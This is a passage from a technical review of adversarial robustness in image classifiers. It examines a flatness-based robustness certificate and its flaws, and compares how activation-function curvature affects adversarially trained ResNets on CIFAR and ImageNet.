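2. Because the last layer is linear, one can treat this change in the features as a change in the last layer's weights of the same relative size.
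3. A Taylor expansion over those weights then bounds the change in loss by a first-order term in the gradient, a second-order term (Δ²/2)·κ and a third-order remainder.
4. At a minimum the gradient is zero, so the first-order term disappears. Setting the rest equal to a tolerated loss increase and solving for δ gives a radius within which the loss should not rise by more than that amount.

The first step is valid at kinks because a ReLU feature extractor has a finite Lipschitz constant L, even though its second derivatives are uninformative. In the resulting formula, the certified radius grows as κ falls, up to a finite limit. Walter and colleagues present the formula as a description of how flatness affects robustness and don't claim that it is tight in practice.

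They tested the prediction on ordinarily trained networks by multiplying the last layer's weights by factors from 0.25 to 50. Larger factors make the network more confident and so reduce κ. On CIFAR-10, with a very weak attack, the increase in loss fell towards zero as the factor grew. With a factor of 50, the loss stayed almost constant along the attack's path and then rose abruptly.

If the last layer has no bias, as in their formulas, this rescaling doesn't change which score is highest on any image, clean or perturbed, so accuracy under worst-case perturbations is the same at every scaling factor. The experiment shows that κ can predict changes in the loss near an image, but can also fall almost to zero without the network becoming any more robust.

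An attack with the usual budget of 8/255 revealed a further limitation. Over ten steps, κ rose to a peak and then fell almost to zero, while the loss kept growing before levelling off. The closed form explains this, because its factor ŷⱼ(1 − ŷⱼ) is largest near the decision boundary, where the network is uncertain, and approaches zero when the network is confident, whether or not it is right. Walter and colleagues call the region beyond the boundary the "Uncanny Valley".

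They also describe the gradients there as nearly vanishing, which isn't true of cross-entropy with the correct label. When the network is confidently wrong, the slope of the loss as a function of the scores is close to its maximum. The region is flat only in the sense that the loss is nearly linear in the scores, with almost no curvature.

### Objections to the certificate

In *When a Flatness Proxy Is Not a Function*, Opazo (2026) disputes the step that removes the gradient. Training minimizes the average loss, so at a minimum the average gradient is zero, but the gradients of individual examples generally aren't. For cross-entropy with nonzero features, no finite weights make the gradient of a single example zero. The certificate concerns individual images, so it needs the first-order term.

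Opazo's counterexample has three training examples, all with x = 1, two of them in class 1 and one in class 0. The weights (0, ln 2) minimize the average loss and give class 1 a probability of 2/3. At these weights the gradients of the three examples cancel, although none of them is zero. If an attacker moves one of the class-1 inputs from 1 to 0.99, its loss rises by 0.00232. The certificate allows a rise of only 0.000011, so the actual rise is more than 210 times the bound. Nearly all of the rise comes from the omitted first-order term, since the loss has a slope of about 0.231 in the input and the input moves by 0.01.

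The error also affects trained networks. Opazo perturbed the last-layer features of five CIFAR-10 ResNets on 2,048 test images. For changes of 0.1% of the feature norm, the first-order term that the certificate omits was typically about ten times the second-order term it keeps. The radius calculated from curvature alone was meant to limit the loss increase to 0.10, but it allowed a larger increase in 24.43% of cases.

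Another objection concerns the factor ‖w‖². Adding the same vector to every row of w shifts all the scores for an image by the same amount, which leaves the predicted probabilities unchanged but can make ‖w‖², and hence κ, arbitrarily large. In the three-example problem, the weights (10, 10 + ln 2) give the same predictions as (0, ln 2), but κ rises from 0.21 to about 95. The certified radius therefore depends on an arbitrary choice of weights, although that alone wouldn't make the certificate invalid.

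Subtracting the average row from every row removes this ambiguity and gives the smallest κ among the equivalent choices. The effect can be small. In the five ResNets, the uncentred measure started about 10 to 12% above the centred one, and weight decay brought the two together during training. Setting one class's weights to zero, a standard convention in statistics, doubles the measure on average.

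Opazo also derives a replacement for the bound. Let g be the gradient of the loss with respect to the features and D the largest distance between any two rows of w. For any change d in the features, the loss rises by at most

‖g‖·‖d‖ + (D²/8)·‖d‖²

Adding a common vector to the rows changes neither g nor D. In the counterexample, this bound is 0.002317, just above the true increase. For a tolerated loss increase of 0.0001, the certified radius shrinks from 0.030 to about 0.0004. On the trained networks, the bound was typically within 4% of the actual increase for the smallest feature changes tested, but 38 times too large for changes of 1% of the feature norm.

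The repaired bound applies to changes in the features, so extending it to images still requires a reliable Lipschitz constant for the rest of the network. For small changes, the bound depends mainly on the gradient, so two networks with equally flat last layers can have very different certified radii. The quadratic bound over inputs depends on the gradient in the same way. Opazo's correction doesn't affect the closed form for κ or the observation that attacks can end in regions where κ is almost zero.

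## Experiments that change only the activation function

Formulas for the Hessian can suggest that a less curved activation should help. Singla and colleagues tested this by training networks that differed only in the activation function σ. Lower curvature had a large, consistent effect on the robust generalization gap. Its effect on robust overfitting depended on the dataset, and on CIFAR-10 the drop from best to final robust accuracy shrank only because the best accuracy was lower.

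### Design and likely noise

Singla and colleagues trained a ResNet-18 with each activation for 200 epochs, using batches of 128 images and a weight decay of 5 × 10⁻⁴. They cut the learning rate tenfold at epochs 100 and 150. They held out a tenth of the training images to pick the best checkpoint, leaving 45,000 for training. The training attack used ten PGD steps of size 2/255 within a budget of 8/255. The test attack was somewhat stronger, with 20 steps and five random starts.

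Singla and colleagues give one figure per setting and report no repeated runs or error bars, so the noise has to be estimated from other evidence. With 10,000 test images, an accuracy near 50% has a sampling error of about half a point. Rice and colleagues averaged robust test error on CIFAR-10 over the last five epochs and reported a spread of ±0.41 points. Singla and colleagues also give two robust test accuracies, 49.25% and 49.47%, for what is evidently the same ReLU network, since its other accuracies agree in both places. Noise could therefore explain a difference of less than half a point, but not one of ten points or more.

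Singla and colleagues give the same training accuracies in the earlier workshop version of the paper, so they evidently attacked the same networks there, with ten steps instead of 20, rather than training new ones. The later figures are slightly biased because they subtract test accuracy under the 20-step attack from training accuracy that seems to come from the ten-step one. This inflates the CIFAR-10 gaps by 0.2 to 0.7 points. The difference is negligible for ReLU, but the smallest gap in the paper, 1.76 points, is only 1.14 when both attacks have ten steps.

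### Five activations on two datasets

The main comparison covers four smooth activations and ReLU. All figures are robust accuracies in percent, and the last column is the best checkpoint's accuracy minus the final checkpoint's.

| Dataset | Activation | Training, end | Test, end | Test, best | Gap | Drop |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | LiSHT | 92.27 | 47.21 | 50.31 | 45.06 | 3.10 |
| | ReLU | 82.46 | 49.25 | 51.06 | 33.21 | 1.81 |
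| | GELU | 65.45 | 49.31 | 50.15 | 16.14 | 0.84 |
| | Mish | 57.00 | 49.18 | 49.62 | 7.82 | 0.44 |
| | SiLU | 56.15 | 48.91 | 49.41 | 7.24 | 0.50 |
| CIFAR-100 | LiSHT | 93.58 | 18.62 | 22.48 | 74.96 | 3.86 |
| | ReLU | 79.87 | 18.81 | 25.91 | 61.06 | 7.10 |
| | GELU | 57.96 | 21.56 | 26.33 | 36.40 | 4.77 |
| | Mish | 39.65 | 24.27 | 25.88 | 15.38 | 1.61 |
| | SiLU | 37.81 | 24.29 | 25.82 | 13.52 | 1.53 |

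The paper is slightly unclear about whether the best-checkpoint accuracies come from test or validation images. Singla and colleagues compare them directly with the final test accuracies, so the drops here are calculated on the assumption that both are test accuracies.

*Smooth Adversarial Training* (2020) reported that every smooth activation it compared with ReLU made networks substantially more robust. LiSHT is also smooth, but on CIFAR-10 it has a larger gap than ReLU, a larger drop and a lower peak, so smoothness alone isn't enough to improve robustness.

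On CIFAR-10, replacing ReLU with SiLU reduces the drop between peak and final robust accuracy from 1.81 points to 0.50. The drop shrinks because SiLU's peak is 1.65 points lower, and its final accuracy is no better than ReLU's (48.91% against 49.25%). Stopping the ReLU network early gives 51.06% robust accuracy and 81.62% clean accuracy, both higher than the fully trained SiLU network's 48.91% and 80.55%. This weakens the main practical reason for training to the end.

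The ReLU baseline also doesn't overfit much in this experiment. Keeping its peak accuracy would have gained only 1.81 points in Singla and colleagues' CIFAR-10 setting, while Rice and colleagues found a drop of 8.2 points on CIFAR-10, more than four times as large. The final accuracies are similar (49.25% for Singla and colleagues and 48.6% for Rice and colleagues), but Rice and colleagues' run peaked at 56.8%. That figure matches the one they give for a much wider network, and their ResNet-18 peaked at 53.3%, so network size probably explains part of the difference.

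The CIFAR-100 results support low curvature much more strongly. ReLU loses 7.10 points of robust accuracy, close to the 6.7 that Rice and colleagues found. SiLU peaks at almost the same accuracy as ReLU (25.82% against 25.91%) but ends at 24.29%, while ReLU ends at 18.81%. This time SiLU's smaller drop comes almost entirely from a better final network. The fully trained SiLU network still has 1.62 points lower robust accuracy than the early-stopped ReLU network, but its clean accuracy is 1.60 points higher (52.65% against 51.05%), which is a reasonable trade for some purposes.

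### A lower loss without higher accuracy

The paper's opening figure plots robust loss on CIFAR-10 instead of robust accuracy, which makes SiLU look considerably better. SiLU's robust test loss stays low to the end of training and is below even that of the best ReLU checkpoint, but its robust accuracy is lower than that checkpoint's.

Test loss and test error can lead to different conclusions because cross-entropy depends on how confident the network is. If a network misclassifies an image but gives the correct class a probability of 0.2, the loss is about 1.6. If it gives the correct class a probability of only 0.001, the loss is about 6.9, but the image still counts as one error. A network that has fitted its training data closely tends to make confident mistakes on new images, so its test loss can be much higher than that of a less confident network with the same accuracy.

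SiLU's low loss may therefore largely reflect lower confidence. Lower confidence could help someone who relies on the predicted probabilities, but it doesn't mean that fewer attacks succeed.

### Sweeps of PSwish and LeakyReLU

Replacing one named activation with another changes several properties at once, so Singla and colleagues also varied one parameter at a time, first β in PSwish (which approaches ReLU as β grows) and then the negative-side slope k in LeakyReLU. All the networks are ResNet-18s trained on CIFAR-10, and the results are from the final checkpoint.

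| Activation | Robust, training | Robust, test | Gap | Clean, training | Clean, test |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| PSwish, β = 0.5 | 47.00 | 45.24 | 1.76 | 75.39 | 73.57 |
| PSwish, β = 1 (SiLU) | 56.15 | 48.91 | 7.24 | 85.79 | 80.55 |
| PSwish, β = 2 | 69.65 | 49.60 | 20.05 | 94.57 | 83.39 |
| PSwish, β = 4 | 83.00 | 49.92 | 33.08 | 98.82 | 84.48 |
| PSwish, β = 10 | 89.20 | 50.63 | 38.57 | 99.70 | 83.57 |
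| LeakyReLU, k = 0.5 | 52.74 | 48.71 | 4.03 | 82.99 | 79.56 |
| LeakyReLU, k = 0.3 | 63.06 | 49.62 | 13.44 | 92.00 | 83.56 |
| LeakyReLU, k = 0.2 | 69.64 | 49.34 | 20.30 | 95.37 | 84.21 |
| LeakyReLU, k = 0 (ReLU) | 82.46 | 49.47 | 32.99 | 98.90 | 83.73 |
| LeakyReLU, k = −0.2 | 85.89 | 48.16 | 37.73 | 99.47 | 83.01 |

(For β = 1 the paper prints a gap of 7.31, but its own accuracies give 7.24.)

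The gap grows steadily with β in the first sweep and with the slope difference |1 − k| in the second. These differences in the gap are too large to be noise. LeakyReLU has a kink at every value of k in the table, so a small gap doesn't require a smooth activation.

In the PSwish sweep, test accuracy is highest at β = 10, where the gap is largest, and lowest at β = 0.5, where the gap is close to zero. Choosing among the five networks by smallest gap alone would therefore select the one with the lowest test accuracy. That network misclassifies a quarter of its training images even when they are unaltered.

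LeakyReLU loses less accuracy. At k = 0.3, the gap is 59% smaller than ReLU's, and robust and clean test accuracy are both within 0.2 points of ReLU's. At k = 0.5, robust test accuracy is 0.76 points below ReLU's and clean test accuracy is 4.17 points below. So a moderate leak doesn't measurably reduce accuracy, but it doesn't visibly improve the final network either.

### Why the gap closes

The gap can shrink because training accuracy falls or because test accuracy rises. The next table gives the change in each, in percentage points, for four of the comparisons.

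| Change | Training | Test | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| LeakyReLU, k = 0 to 0.5 (CIFAR-10) | −29.72 | −0.76 | −28.96 |
| ReLU to SiLU (CIFAR-10) | −26.31 | −0.34 | −25.97 |
| PSwish, β = 10 to 0.5 (CIFAR-10) | −42.20 | −5.39 | −36.81 |
| ReLU to SiLU (CIFAR-100) | −42.06 | +5.48 | −47.54 |

In all three CIFAR-10 comparisons, the gap between training and test accuracy shrinks only because the network does worse on its training images. Test accuracy also falls, which alone would have widened the gap. On CIFAR-100, better test accuracy accounts for about 12% of the reduction.

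The main comparison and the two sweeps include 13 different activations on CIFAR-10. Robust training accuracy ranges from 47.00% to 92.27% across them, but robust test accuracy ranges only from 45.24% to 50.63%. Differences in the gap between training and test accuracy therefore mostly reflect how well each network fitted its training data.

A kink in the activation function seems to make no difference to the gap when robust training accuracy is the same. PSwish with β = 2 and LeakyReLU with k = 0.2 both reach a robust training accuracy of about 69.6%. Their gaps are 20.05 and 20.30, although the peak curvature of PSwish is 1 and that of LeakyReLU is infinite. PSwish with β = 4 and ReLU both reach about 83%, and their gaps are 33.08 and 33.21.

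The simplest explanation is that the less curved activations make the network underfit. This is expected for LeakyReLU with k = 0.5, which is close to a straight line. PSwish networks could compensate with larger weights, but the starting weights and weight decay both make this less likely.

Preventing memorisation lowers training accuracy, because memorised images count towards it, so a 30-point fall could mean that low curvature worked as intended. But if the network had lost only its memorised images, its peak robust accuracy and clean test accuracy should have held up. On CIFAR-10, SiLU's peak robust accuracy is 1.65 points below ReLU's, and its final clean accuracy is 3.18 points lower. On CIFAR-100, SiLU matches ReLU's peak and ends with slightly higher clean accuracy. SiLU therefore seems to remove mostly harmful fitting on CIFAR-100 but some useful fitting on CIFAR-10.

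For LeakyReLU, the published figures don't show whether robust overfitting occurs, because the table gives only final checkpoints. Singla and colleagues say in their introduction that robust overfitting does not occur when the approximate curvature is low, but their sweep measures the gap between final training and test accuracy, not the drop from the best test accuracy to the final one. At k = 0.5, the final training accuracy is 52.74% and the final test accuracy is 48.71%. If the best test accuracy was no higher than the final training accuracy, the drop could have been anything up to 4.03 points, a range that includes ReLU's 1.81. The drop was probably small, since SiLU and Mish have similar training accuracies and lost only about half a point, but this is a guess based on other activations.

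To separate the effect of curvature from that of underfitting, one would limit a ReLU network to the SiLU network's training accuracy by other means, such as fewer channels or stronger weight decay. If its robust test accuracy then dropped as little as the SiLU network's, low curvature would be just one of many ways to limit the fit. Singla and colleagues don't report such a control.

Rice and colleagues' tests of ordinary regularisation offer the closest comparison. They found that penalties on the size of the weights removed robust overfitting completely only when they drastically over-regularised the network. Cutout, which blanks out a patch of each training image, and mixup, which trains on blends of two images, were either too weak to prevent overfitting or so strong that the network fitted poorly, depending on the setting. At their best settings, a ResNet-18 trained to the end reached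 51.2% robust accuracy with cutout and 50.9% with mixup. Singla and colleagues reached 49.22% with SiLU under a ten-step attack. The comparison is rough because they held out more images, but it gives no evidence that low curvature regularises better than cutout or mixup.

Extra training data makes memorisation less of a problem, so a network that can fit more should benefit more from it. Dai and colleagues trained ResNet-18 models with TRADES on CIFAR-10 and tested them with AutoAttack. Without extra data, SiLU was slightly ahead of ReLU, at 49.0% against 48.5%. With extra data, ReLU rose to 56.2% and SiLU only to 53.7%. Softplus, which has half of SiLU's peak curvature, rose from 41.4% to 47.5% and fell further behind ReLU. These results are what we would expect if the smoother activations underfit. However, *Uncovering the Limits of Adversarial Training against Norm-Bounded Adversarial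 Examples* (2020) found that extra unlabelled images increased SiLU's advantage over ReLU from 0.8 points to 1.13, so the effect isn't universal.

### Which measure predicts the gaps

If curvature explains how well a network fits, the right measure of curvature should rank the activations in the same order as their gaps. The table sorts all 13 activations by their gap on CIFAR-10. The fourth column gives the change in slope when a neuron's input moves from −0.5 to 0.5.

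| Activation | Peak curvature | Total slope change | Slope change, −0.5 to 0.5 | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PSwish, β = 0.5 | 0.25 | 1 | 0.25 | 1.76 |
| LeakyReLU, k = 0.5 | ∞ | 0.5 | 0.50 | 4.03 |
| SiLU | 0.5 | 1 | 0.48 | 7.24 |
| Mish | 0.644 | 1 | 0.60 | 7.82 |
| LeakyReLU, k = 0.3 | ∞ | 0.7 | 0.70 | 13.44 |
| GELU | 0.798 | 1 | 0.73 | 16.14 |
| PSwish, β = 2 | 1 | 1 | 0.86 | 20.05 |
| LeakyReLU, k = 0.2 | ∞ | 0.8 | 0.80 | 20.30 |
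| PSwish, β = 4 | 2 | 1 | 1.18 | 33.08 |
| ReLU | ∞ | 1 | 1.00 | 33.21 |
| LeakyReLU, k = −0.2 | ∞ | 1.2 | 1.20 | 37.73 |
| PSwish, β = 10 | 5 | 1 | 1.05 | 38.57 |
| LiSHT | 2 | 2 | 1.71 | 45.06 |

Peak curvature correctly orders by gap the seven smooth activations whose slope rises by 1 in total. It fails for LiSHT, which has the same peak as PSwish with β = 4 but a gap 12 points larger, and it can't distinguish the LeakyReLUs from one another. Total slope change orders the LeakyReLUs correctly and puts LiSHT above ReLU, but it is the same for GELU, SiLU, ReLU and PSwish at every β. Each measure works within the family of activations for which Singla and colleagues used it.

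The slope change over a fixed distance has a rank correlation of 0.96 with the gap across all of them, and the two rankings disagree only on activations with similar values. The slope change also explains why PSwish with β = 10 can have a larger gap than ReLU even though ReLU's bend is sharper.

Singla and colleagues didn't use this measure, and nobody recorded how far the neuron inputs in these networks moved, so the distance of 0.5 on each side is a convenient choice. The measure ranks the five activations in the main comparison correctly at any distance from about 0.26 to 0.75, but at 1 it would wrongly put GELU above ReLU. The fit also comes from single runs, and since the gap mostly reflects training accuracy, the measure actually predicts how closely a network of this size can fit its data.

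It doesn't predict the best-to-final drop nearly as well. On CIFAR-100, LiSHT has the largest gap but only the third-largest drop, after ReLU and GELU. LiSHT and ReLU finish with almost the same robust accuracy (18.62% and 18.81%), and LiSHT's drop is smaller than ReLU's because its peak is 3.43 points lower. A measure of activation curvature would have to predict both the peak and the final accuracy to predict the drop.

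### Network width and double descent

Singla and colleagues also tested whether low curvature changes the effect of making a network wider. In many settings, test error first falls as networks grow, then rises until they are just large enough to fit the training data, and then falls again, a pattern called double descent. Rice and colleagues had observed this pattern in the error of adversarially trained ReLU networks at the end of training, but the error of the best checkpoint kept falling as the networks grew.

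The test used wide ResNets with ReLU and SiLU, and averaged robust test error over the last three epochs of each run. When plotted against width, ReLU's error had the usual hump, while SiLU's kept decreasing. At the end of training, a SiLU network of width factor 4 did as well as a ReLU network of width factor 15. Singla and colleagues didn't test the other activations because wide networks take too much computation to train, and a comparison of only two activations can't show a trend with curvature.

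At width factor 15, however, ReLU and SiLU had about the same final error. Singla and colleagues concede that low-curvature activations "may not be useful for models with large width". The two comparisons also imply that SiLU did about as well at width 4 as at width 15, so most of its benefit from width came by width 4.

Underfitting could also explain the missing hump. The hump appears around the size at which a network can just fit its training data, and a SiLU network fits less of that data than a ReLU network of the same width. For SiLU, that size may lie beyond the widths tested. Training accuracies for the wide networks would help to decide this, but the paper doesn't report them. It also doesn't report their best checkpoints, so one can't tell whether the drop disappears at any width.

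### Related comparisons

Nobody appears to have published a replication of the LeakyReLU sweep. Some later papers compare activation functions under adversarial training, but they test LeakyReLU at only one slope or not at all.

The closest comparison is by Yu and colleagues, who trained ResNet-18 models on CIFAR-10 with DAJAT, an adversarial training method based on data augmentation. They ran each setting once and tested the models with AutoAttack.

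| Activation | Slope change, −0.5 to 0.5 | Clean accuracy | Robust accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| GELU | 0.73 | 84.88 | 51.69 |
| ReLU | 1.00 | 85.23 | 51.37 |
| LeakyReLU, k = 0.01 | 0.99 | 84.52 | 51.24 |
| Mish | 0.60 | 82.63 | 48.75 |
| SiLU | 0.48 | 82.53 | 48.08 |
| ELU | 0.39 | 78.39 | 43.11 |

GELU, ReLU, Mish and SiLU rank in the same order as in Singla and colleagues' final CIFAR-10 results, but the differences are larger here, with SiLU 3.29 points behind ReLU. A LeakyReLU with k = 0.01 is almost identical to ReLU, so its similar accuracy doesn't show how larger values of k would perform.

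ELU provides a small independent test of the measures. It equals z for positive inputs and e^z − 1 for negative ones, and Yu and colleagues list its peak curvature as 1.0, which is higher than GELU's. By that measure, ELU should fit at least as well as GELU, but it has the lowest clean and robust accuracy in the table. This is consistent with the fixed-distance measure, since ELU's slope changes by only 0.39 between −0.5 and 0.5, less than SiLU's. However, ELU also differs from the others in its output for large negative inputs. Yu and colleagues give neither training accuracies nor best checkpoints for these runs, so the results don't directly test either the gap or the drop.

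In *Studying Various Activation Functions and Non-IID Data for Machine Learning Model Robustness*, Dang, Hapuarachchi and colleagues (2025) compared 11 activations, each with three kinds of training attack and two learning-rate schedules, and found that ReLU usually did best. They measured accuracy under a single-step attack, which is too weak to reveal modest differences in robustness. They tested RReLU, a LeakyReLU whose negative slope varies randomly, but not a series of fixed slopes.

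Singla and colleagues also used the same weight decay, 5 × 10⁻⁴, in all their comparisons. *Revisiting Residual Networks for Adversarial Robustness* (2022) found that the robustness of networks with smooth activations is sensitive to weight decay, so it chose a value for each activation from 1, 2 and 5 × 10⁻⁴ before comparing them. A smaller value than Singla and colleagues used might let SiLU networks fit their training data better, which could both raise their peak accuracy and widen their gap.

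## Whether low activation curvature raises robust accuracy

In Singla and colleagues' CIFAR-10 experiments, low activation curvature closed the gap between training and test accuracy but did not make the networks more robust on new images. Other researchers have searched for the activation that gives the highest robust accuracy. The low-curvature SiLU did best on ImageNet, but the best results on CIFAR-10 have mostly come from smooth activations with a peak curvature about ten times SiLU's.

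### Smooth activations on ImageNet

Later work on this question generally starts from *Smooth Adversarial Training*. Its main experiments used a ResNet-50, which is larger than ResNet-18, with a perturbation budget of 4/255. They used a one-step attack in training to save computation and a 200-step attack in testing.

| Activation | Peak curvature | Robust accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| ReLU | ∞ | 33.0% |
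| Softplus with α = 10 | 2.5 | 38.7% |
| SmoothReLU | α (learned, starting at 400) | 40.3% |
| ELU | 1 | 41.1% |
| SiLU | 0.5 | 42.3% |

SmoothReLU is zero for negative inputs and z − ln(αz + 1)/α for positive ones. Among Softplus, ELU and SiLU, the functions with lower peak curvature give higher robust accuracy, which is some of the best evidence that low curvature improves it. But these functions also differ in shape, and another experiment in the same paper suggests that much of the benefit comes from something other than low curvature.

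The researchers kept ReLU in the forward pass, which computes the network's output, but used the slope of softplus (with α = 10), a smooth approximation of ReLU, in the backward pass, which computes gradients. Doing this only for the attack raised robust accuracy by 1.5 points, doing it only for the weight updates raised it by 2.8, and doing both raised it by 3.9. The finished network was still an ordinary ReLU network. Using softplus in the forward pass as well added another 1.8 points. About two thirds of softplus's lead over ReLU therefore came from the gradients used in training and didn't require a smoother activation in the finished network.

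The smoother gradients also helped the network fit its training data. When only the weight updates used them, the training loss fell from 2.71 to 2.59. Closer fitting can't be the whole explanation, though. Training the ReLU network for twice as long also lowered the loss, to 2.62, but robust accuracy fell by 1.8 points while clean accuracy rose by 2.6 points, which looks like robust overfitting.

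The paper also tested kinks of different sizes. For negative inputs, ELU is a(e^z − 1), so its slope is continuous at zero only if a = 1. At a = 2, the slope drops from 2 to 1 there, a jump as large as ReLU's, and robust accuracy fell by 7.9 points to 33.2%. CELU, a variant that is smooth for every a, lost only 0.5 points at a = 2. This suggests that kinks lower robust accuracy, but a steeper activation could also make a network less robust, and ELU's slope reaches 2 when a = 2, whereas CELU's never exceeds 1.

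The ranking changed on CIFAR-10. With a ResNet-18, again trained with a single attack step, softplus beat ReLU by 2.3 points under AutoAttack and GELU beat it by 0.7, but SiLU and ELU did significantly worse than ReLU. Their error rates on the training images were also 4.1 and 10.6 points higher than ReLU's, so the low-curvature activations seem to underfit here, as they did for Singla and colleagues.

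Weight decay may be one reason why SiLU did so much better on ImageNet. The ImageNet networks used a weight decay of 1 × 10⁻⁴, a fifth of Singla and colleagues' value, which makes it easier for a SiLU network's weights to grow and sharpen the activation's bend. But *Uncovering the Limits of Adversarial Training against Norm-Bounded Adversarial Examples* found SiLU slightly ahead of ReLU on CIFAR-10 even with a weight decay of 5 × 10⁻⁴, using ten attack steps and a WRN-28-10 (a ResNet with 28 layers and ten times the usual width).

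SiLU's lead in robust accuracy without extra data was 0.8 points. The lead is probably real, since ten runs of the baseline network gave 50.80% with a spread of ±0.23 points, but it is much smaller than the 9.3 points on ImageNet. The other smooth activations showed no consistent advantage, and their ranking changed when the researchers added unlabelled images. The researchers concluded that ReLU remains a good choice.

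### Fixed and learned shapes

Dai and colleagues studied the shape of the activation more systematically in a 2021 preprint. They first trained ResNet-18 models on ordinary images, to separate the direct effect of shape from the effect of adversarial training. Such networks have no robustness against strong attacks, so the team used two weak ones, Square Attack with only 1,000 queries and a search for the smallest budget at which four-step PGD succeeds. Robustness rose and then fell as the peak curvature of PSwish and softplus increased. It also improved when the activation gave positive outputs for negative inputs, as LeakyReLU does when k is negative.

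For the version published in 2022, Dai and colleagues repeated the study with ten-step adversarial training and AutoAttack, using three runs per shape. The curvature finding held up. Plain softplus reached about 44% robust accuracy, SiLU about 47.5% and ReLU about 48%, while sharper versions of softplus and PSwish exceeded 49%. The best α was about 5, which for PSwish means a peak curvature of about 2.5. However, positive outputs for negative inputs no longer helped, and the best negative-side slope was zero. Results from weak attacks on ordinarily trained networks are evidently poor predictors of how an activation will behave in adversarial training.

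The team then made the shape learnable. All layers shared a single α, which started at 1 and changed during adversarial training along with the weights. Without extra data, training ended at these values:

| Activation | Network | Learned α | Peak curvature |
|---|---|---|---|
| PSwish | ResNet-18 | 9.38 | 4.7 |
| PSwish | WRN-28-10 | 10.90 | 5.5 |
| Softplus | ResNet-18 | 27.34 | 6.8 |
| Softplus | WRN-28-10 | 39.77 | 9.9 |

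The peaks started at 0.5 for PSwish and 0.25 for softplus, so training made both activations much sharper. It raised α because a higher α lowered the loss on the training images. The learned values aren't necessarily the best for new images, and in the experiments with fixed shapes the best α was only about half the value learned for PSwish.

Dai and colleagues attribute part of the benefit of learnable activations to greater expressivity. This can't be right for PSwish and softplus, because rescaling the weights can reproduce the effect of any positive α, as shown earlier. The published version makes the same argument about a ReLU with a learnable positive slope and concludes that any difference from ordinary ReLU must come from optimisation.

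### Six million extra images

If low curvature reduces accuracy by making networks underfit, the reduction should be largest when training data is plentiful. Dai and colleagues' largest experiment comes close to testing this. They added six million images generated by a model trained on CIFAR-10 and labelled them with a separate classifier. The table gives the published version's figures for robust accuracy under AutoAttack. For PSSiLU, the team's own activation, both parameters, a and b, were learned during training.

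| Activation | WRN-28-10, CIFAR-10 only | WRN-28-10, with synthetic images | ResNet-18, with synthetic images |
|---|---|---|---|
| Softplus | 44.41 | 49.14 | 49.41 |
| SiLU | 48.39 | 55.10 | 54.07 |
| ReLU | 51.95 | 59.27 | 53.67 |
| PSwish, learned α | 51.92 | 60.37 | 55.20 |
| Softplus, learned α | 52.74 | 60.94 | 56.78 |
| PSSiLU | 51.47 | 61.96 | 58.21 |

With synthetic images, SiLU ends up 4.17 points behind ReLU on the wide network, and plain softplus more than ten points behind. On ResNet-18, SiLU is slightly ahead of ReLU. ReLU gains 5.60 points from the larger network, while SiLU gains only 1.03 and softplus nothing. Low-curvature activations therefore seem to reduce accuracy most when the network is large enough to make good use of the extra data. This agrees with Singla and colleagues' finding that SiLU's advantage at the end of training disappears in very wide networks.

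The preprint also found that learnable activations could reach higher robust accuracy on training images than fixed ones. This gain carried over to test images only with added synthetic images, which gave the network enough data to keep it from fitting noise.

PSSiLU led ReLU by 2.69 points on the wide network, but its shape accounts for only part of that lead. Training drove b to zero, which turns PSSiLU into PSwish, and PSwish with a learned α led ReLU by only 1.10 points. PSSiLU therefore beat PSwish by 1.59 points even though both networks ended up with activations from the same family. Dai and colleagues suggest that the extra parameter made optimisation easier. Chance may also have contributed, since they trained each network once and chose the checkpoint by its accuracy on the test set.

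The results without synthetic images are less stable. In the preprint, SiLU beat ReLU on ResNet-18 by 46.78% to 44.58%. In the published version, ReLU won by 48.46% to 47.41%, mainly because its accuracy had risen by almost four points. The preprint lowered the learning rate gradually, while the published version describes abrupt cuts at epochs 100 and 150, at least for the experiments with fixed shapes. Rice and colleagues found that gradual schedules reduce the best robust accuracy of ReLU networks, so a change of schedule could account for the reversal. The published text still reports a 2.28-point lead for PSSiLU over ReLU on the wide network without extra data. That figure matches the preprint's table, but in the published table PSSiLU is 0.48 points behind.

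### Learned slopes on the negative side

Dai and colleagues also trained networks with PReLU, which is LeakyReLU with a learnable k. Learning k tests the slope difference |1 − k| just as learning α tests peak curvature. k started at 0, as in ReLU, and fell to −0.41 in the ResNet-18 and −0.46 in the WRN-28-10, so the slope difference grew from 1 to more than 1.4. Going by Singla and colleagues' results, a smaller difference would reduce the gap.

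PReLU didn't improve robust accuracy. Without extra data, it reached 47.27% on ResNet-18, where ReLU reached 48.46%, and 48.51% on the wide network, where ReLU reached 51.95%. With synthetic images, the gaps shrank to 0.01 and 0.53 points. We would expect these results if a larger slope difference helps the network fit its training images, including some of their noise, and extra data makes that less harmful. Singla and colleagues' LeakyReLU with k = −0.2 also had higher training accuracy than ReLU but lower test accuracy.

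A smaller slope difference didn't help either. In Dai and colleagues' published experiments with fixed slopes, robust accuracy was highest at k = 0, which is ReLU. These experiments come closer to repeating Singla and colleagues' LeakyReLU series than the other comparisons do. But the tested slopes are 0.5 apart, so they leave out 0.2 and 0.3, where Singla and colleagues found almost no loss of accuracy. Dai and colleagues also don't report the gap or the best-to-final drop for these networks.

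### Tuning the peak curvature

Yu and colleagues give the most specific recommendation, a peak curvature between 4 and 10. They tested softplus, PSwish, and a third family, z times the slope of PSwish, which has small extra ripples in its second derivative.

Yu and colleagues trained ResNet-18 models on CIFAR-10 with DAJAT, the augmentation-based method, for every whole number α from 1 to 50. The three functions gave clearly different curves when AutoAttack accuracy was plotted against α, but the curves nearly coincided when it was plotted against peak curvature, up to a peak curvature of about 15. Robust accuracy rose until peak curvature reached about 4, was highest between 4 and 10, and then declined. They found the same range with two other training methods (TRADES and DKL), with a WRN-28-10 and on CIFAR-100.

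For the comparison with standard activations, they set the peak to 7:

| Activation | Peak curvature | Clean accuracy | Robust accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Softplus, α = 28 | 7 | 86.65 | 54.57 |
| PSwish, α = 14 | 7 | 87.24 | 54.79 |
| Third function, α = 7 | 7 | 86.08 | 54.49 |
| ReLU | ∞ | 85.23 | 51.37 |
| LeakyReLU, k = 0.01 | ∞ | 84.52 | 51.24 |
| SiLU | 0.5 | 82.53 | 48.08 |

PSwish with a peak of 7 beats SiLU by 6.71 points in robust accuracy, although the two differ only in α. It beats ReLU by 3.42 points and also has higher clean accuracy. Improving both is unusual, since robust training methods often raise one but lower the other.

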